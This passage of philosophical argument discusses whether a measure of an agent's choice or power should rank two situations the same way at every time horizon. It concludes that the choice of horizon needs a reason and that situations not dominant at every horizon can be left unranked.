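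The other view is that the strong requirement was a mistake. X offers more choice at one step and Y offers more at two, so a measure that ranked them the same way at both horizons would be wrong at one of them. The faster of two runners over 100 metres may be the slower over a marathon, and that doesn't make speed ill-defined. Time differs here from the colour of the tablets, because recording the colour describes the same choice in more detail, whereas changing the horizon changes which outcomes we are asking about.

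The second view seems right about the strong form. Ann and Ben show that this form conflicts with strict monotonicity even without neutrality, and strict monotonicity is much easier to defend than the claim that an advantage at one time must be an advantage at all times. But the first view is right that the choice of horizon needs a reason. When we want to predict an agent, the agent's own discount rate can be that reason. When we want to help a person, the reason has to come from their circumstances, such as when the rent is due or how long they expect to live in the town. If we know none of this, we can still rank one situation above another when it gives more power at every horizon, and leave pairs like X and Y unranked.
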